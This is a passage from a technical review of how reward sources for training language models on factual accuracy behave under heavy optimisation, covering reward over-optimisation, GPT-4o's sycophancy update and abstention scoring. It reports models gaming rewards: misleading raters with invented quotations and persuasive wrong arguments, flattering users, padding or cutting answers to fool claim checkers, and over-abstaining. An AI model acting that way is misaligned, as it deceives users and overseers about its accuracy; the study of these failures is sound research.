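Advocates of outside checking would have to show that false claims about unfamiliar subjects do not increase as training continues. They would also have to show that the extra true claims reflect better recall, which they could test by asking the model about the same facts in different words and in both directions. Chen and colleagues come closest to showing the first, but their reward also favoured "I don't know", so their result may not hold for labels that only rank answers by their share of true claims.

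Tian and colleagues found that labels checked against Wikipedia worked better than labels based on the model's own confidence. This result cannot settle whether labels should record what is true or what the model knows, because the two kinds of label differed on both lucky guesses and firm misconceptions. A useful test would vary the labels for lucky guesses and firm misconceptions separately. It should also include a large current model, which may have stored facts that a small model never stored, but struggle to recall them.

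## What happens when a model is trained hard against each source

Early in training, the easiest way for a model to earn more reward is usually to write better answers. Once those gains run out, exploiting mistakes in the reward becomes easier, and over-optimisation begins. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true reward. Over-optimisation is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

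### How the true reward rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators. The researchers fitted a second reward model, the proxy, to the gold model's preferences. They then trained language models to score well on the proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell along this curve:

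$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the trained model's answers. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

The true reward peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where its slope, $a - b - b\log d$, is zero. Training to twice the KL at the peak loses about 8% of the gain, training to four times loses 39%, and training to about 7.4 times loses all of it. A small overshoot therefore does little harm, but a developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell how far past the peak training has gone.

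At a given KL, the penalty for drifting from the reference model raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its benefit was much like that of stopping earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods have the same problem and fit the same curve, with GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall in true reward and may have made it worse.

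Neither experiment measured factual errors.

### Raters and persuasive answers

Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most errors in assertive answers, so a model trained hard on such ratings might learn to hide its errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, another model wrote programs, and computing students had ten minutes to test each one.

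The researchers used reinforcement learning with three rewards that imitated human judgement. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to general chatbot preferences and the other to judgements of similar arguments. For programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly wrote simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
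|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. In the second row, raters did worse than chance after the model was trained. The trained model invented more convincing quotations from the story and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs also became harder to read. One program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

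These results have a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that training had used only the first few hundred words of each story, which left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The reward model was given none of the story. They reran the first of the three settings with full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose.

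They did not repeat the human study, so the finding that raters approved more wrong answers still stands, but the explanation for it changes. A reward model that isn't given the story can't tell which answer is right, so it can only reward a good argument. A rater who judges a biography of Marie Curie without looking anything up is in much the same position. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on the correct answers misled people far less often. Persuasion is therefore mainly a danger when the labeller lacks evidence, which is another reason to show raters the relevant passage.

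### User ratings and judge models

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

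Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model misses the same problems as a reward based on what users like. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

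OpenAI did not report whether the update made more factual errors. It could easily have made more, since a user who believes that Curie was born in Kraków will probably rate an answer that agrees more highly than a correction. OpenAI also did not say how much of the change came from the ratings. It trained GPT-5 with a separate reward based on a sycophancy score. In early tests with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

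Training a model against a judge that rates general quality can also make it less accurate. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with web-checked rewards and, for comparison, with a judge's quality rating as the reward. With the quality rating, the share of wrong claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, the judge gave more weight to elaborate detail than to a factual error.

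### Checkers and true answers that leave things out

A claim checker is harder to flatter, but a model can satisfy it without becoming more informative. Answer A has three true claims out of five (60%) and Answer B has three out of four (75%). The following changes raise the share of true claims without adding any useful fact about Curie:

- **Cutting.** B without its last sentence scores 100%. So does A cut down to her 1903 prize.
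- **Saying the obvious.** "Marie Curie was a scientist. She was a woman. She lived in Europe. She worked in a laboratory." This also scores 100%, and has more true claims than either A or B.
- **Padding.** A followed by ten true statements about radioactivity scores 13 out of 15, or 87%, with both of its errors still in place.

The pressure to cut grows as training succeeds. Take an answer with $S$ true claims out of $N$, and add a claim that has probability $p$ of being true. The expected share rises only if

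$$\frac{S+p}{N+1} > \frac{S}{N}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{S}{N}$$

A claim that is 70% likely to be true raises Answer A's score but lowers Answer B's. As a model drops its weaker claims, its average rises, and claims that used to raise the average begin to lower it. Nothing in the score itself prevents the model from dropping claims until only near-certain ones remain.

OpenAI's models gave somewhat less detailed answers as their error rates fell. The table uses OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT conversations with browsing. The numbers of wrong claims per answer are estimates based on the other two columns.

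| Model | Share of claims wrong | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The fast GPT-5's average answer had 0.9 fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's, but only 0.4 fewer wrong ones. The reasoning version lost more wrong claims than correct ones, with 0.8 fewer wrong claims and 0.5 fewer correct ones than its predecessor, o3. OpenAI does not disclose the rewards used to train these models, so the loss of detail may have other causes, such as a deliberate move to shorter answers. Some of the lost claims may also have been filler.

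### Rewards for detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds two terms to the share of true claims. If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in an answer and supports $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

The second term rewards detail, but each further claim adds less. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge model rates the answer above one written by the untrained model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

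The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different weights and averaged the results over six tests. In the last column, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the untrained model's, so 50% is a tie.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
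| Accuracy and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training for accuracy and detail together gave the best factual scores but the least useful answers, because the model learned to pad. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term prevented most of this padding, and the researchers' main model uses that term without the detail term.

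Rewarding accuracy alone did not make answers shorter here. One possible reason is the extra 1 in the denominator, which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. It gives a perfect one-claim answer 0.5 and a perfect 30-claim answer 0.97, so it also mildly rewards length. A different version of VeriScore graded the final models, and no people checked the claims, so some of the gain may reflect VeriScore's biases.

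Other rewards also add a factual score to something else. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) combines a reward for the correct final answer with the average factual score of the $N$ reasoning steps $z_j$:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

The second term is an average, so a model can raise it by adding obvious steps, just as it can raise a biography's score by adding obvious claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward based on a checklist of facts prepared in advance, rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length. The penalty gives the model more reason to cut, so the checklist and the quality reward have to keep it from dropping detail.

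### All or nothing

The reward that Chen and colleagues used to reduce guessing replaces the share of true claims with a single verdict on the whole answer:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the retrieved pages contradict nothing in } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Answers A and B both earn zero, while "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "I don't know" both earn one. This seems to create an even stronger incentive to say little. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time, compared with 95% for an answer with one claim.

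The penalty for drift explains why the answers can remain informative. As in the earlier majority-vote example, the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. All answers that pass have the same $r$, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change. Ideally, training removes the contradicted answers without shifting probability towards the safest of those that pass. With a graded score, training keeps making the highest-scoring answers more likely relative to the rest.

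These are the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a test in which a judge model compares answers for general quality.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The VeriScore reward cut errors in long answers almost as much, but the answers became vaguer and general quality fell. General quality also suffered when the researchers turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5, and when they had the checker rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. Reducing errors without lowering general quality seems to require both judging the answer as a whole and scoring it yes or no.

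The method is still fragile. The model wrote very short answers when the penalty for drift was too weak. The reward also penalizes only claims that a retrieved page contradicts, so an invention about an obscure person goes unpenalized if no retrieved page covers the subject.

### A checklist for each question

An all-or-nothing reward has no term for what an answer leaves out. In August 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, added one by having language models write a rubric for each training question. A rubric here is a list of required and optional points that a good answer should cover. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

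$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\, r_c/r_t & \text{if } r_c < r_t \\ 0.8 + 0.2\, o_c/o_t & \text{if } r_c = r_t \end{cases}$$

With no optional points, full coverage is 0.8. The researchers' preferred reward is

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}}$$

$G$ is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's.

Suppose the rubric for Curie requires her birthplace, her Nobel Prizes, the elements she discovered and her work on radioactivity. Answers A and B each cover three points and contain an error, so each scores 0.24 before the relevance term. The one-sentence answer about Warsaw scores 0.58, and a correct answer that covers all four points scores 0.82. If a wrong statement still counts as covering its point, attempting the full answer has a higher expected score than giving the one-sentence answer when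 the full answer has more than a 52% chance of being free of errors.

For Qwen3-4B, the different rewards led to these results:

| Reward | Answers with full support | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only ($G$) | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, number of claims and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
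| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but cut coverage by more than a quarter. Adding the rubric to the reward preserved coverage but lost most of that gain. The combined reward worked better on a second model, based on Llama, where it raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%.

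Biographies written from memory are the kind of answer that matters most here, and the share with full support stayed near zero whatever the reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to what the models know. The gains in the averages came from other tests, some of which put the source documents in the prompt.

### Faithful and creative writing

In October 2026, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, proposed a reward that counts good writing only when an answer passes a check for unsupported text. A reward model marks the set $\hat{S}$ of spans that the source does not support:

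$$R_{\text{hallu}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{S} = \emptyset \\ -|\hat{S}|/|y| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R = R_{\text{hallu}} + \mathbb{1}[\hat{S} = \emptyset]\, R_{\text{creat}}$$

$R_{\text{creat}}$ scores the answer against a reference answer on qualities such as helpfulness and novelty. An answer in which a fifth of the text lacks support gets a reward of −0.2, regardless of how well it is written.

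| Training of Qwen3-4B | Summaries with unsupported text | Creative writing | Other hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5% | 12.4% |

Rewarding writing alone more than tripled the rate of unsupported summaries, a clear case of a reward for appeal leading a model to invent more. The conditional reward is probably only part of the reason for HARPO's success, since HARPO also moves gradually from creative prompts to factual ones during training. When Yu and colleagues mixed the prompts at random instead, the rate was 4.1%, no better than averaging the two rewards.

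The same reward model provided the training reward and graded the summaries. On a separate test with human labels, it missed about 28% of the answers that contained unsupported text. Training could have made the summaries more prone to the errors it misses, and the 1.1% figure would not show this. The reward model also checks only whether a summary agrees with its source, not whether the summary is true.

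### When a guess should pay

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model assigns a 40% probability to Marie Curie having died in 1934, giving that answer earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so the model should always answer.

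They propose to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a stated confidence threshold. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then gains from answering if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. The guess about 1934 has an expected score of $0.4 - 0.6 \times 3 = -1.4$, so the model should abstain.

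The same reasoning works for any reward. If a correct answer scores $c$, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $w$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability $p$ that the answer is correct satisfies $p > (a-w)/(c-w)$.

| Scoring | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Threshold of 50% | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
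| Threshold of 90% | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

The last row shows why the all-or-nothing reward relies so heavily on the penalty for drift. After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the short questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

Scoring each claim with the rule from Kalai and colleagues would also keep the threshold for adding a claim from rising with the answer's accuracy, as it does when the score is the share of true claims. With $t$ at 75%, Answer A scores $3 - 2 \times 3 = -3$, Answer B scores 0, the sentence about Warsaw scores 1 and a biography with five true claims scores 5. Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim is more than 75% likely to be true, however accurate the rest of the answer is. Padding would still raise the score, so the rule needs a check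 for relevance. Kalai and colleagues propose the rule for tests and don't report training a model with it.

In OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini without web access answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while GPT-5's small reasoning model answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With a 50% confidence threshold, where a correct answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining to answer scores zero, the older model scores −0.51 per question and the newer one −0.04.

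A model can also state its confidence instead of choosing between an answer and silence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $c$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong):

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward is $p^2$. A wrong answer gets −1 if given with 100% confidence and −0.09 if given with 30%. The model still earns the most by giving its best guess, but overstating its confidence lowers the expected reward.

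### The hallucination tax

Training on a task unrelated to facts can make a model much less likely to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, as in the first row of the scoring table. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. After training, the models almost never gave that reply, even when the question had no answer.

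The researchers then replaced 10% of the problems with unsolvable versions, such as ones missing a necessary number. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on these problems. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after the two kinds of training.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, with 10% unsolvable | Factual, ordinary | Factual, with 10% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
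| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

The behavior carried over from mathematics to factual questions in the three larger models. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell only slightly, but it fell by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models on a set of competition problems.

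The factual test contains only questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. A model that declined every question would score 100%, and the results do not include answerable factual questions. A rate of 99% could therefore reflect good judgement or excessive caution. Shi and colleagues found that about 13% of a sample of their altered problems were faulty, so some of the training may have rewarded the model for declining to answer solvable problems.

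Another result fits the idea that training for reasoning can raise error rates. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that in tests of long factual answers, 44.7% of claims by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without this training. The two models differ in other ways too, so abstention may explain only part of the gap.

### How far each source has been tested

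Reward models fitted to general preferences have been tested hardest, because researchers kept training against them well past the point where it stopped helping. The one large test of user ratings in a real product failed, but several other changes took place at the same time. There is little evidence on human labels about facts. Wen and colleagues used stories and programs, and Wu and colleagues trained only a small, old model on marked errors. No study cited here trains a current model hard against labels from experts or from raters who could see the evidence.

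Researchers have used claim checkers in reinforcement learning several times, but mostly in short runs. The main model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* made a single pass through about 4,000 prompts, writing four answers to each. Chen and colleagues sensibly set a rule to stop training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, so the results give little evidence of what happens when training continues past that point. The studies of sentence-level rewards, including FARCA, also used small models and did not train them until the reward failed.

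Self-confidence has had long runs, but almost entirely on mathematics, where training eventually collapsed.

In the missing experiment for checkers, people would count true and false claims at several points in a long training run, including points well after the answers start to get shorter. At the four dollars per biography that Min and colleagues paid, checking 100 biographies at each of ten points would cost only about 4,000 dollars.
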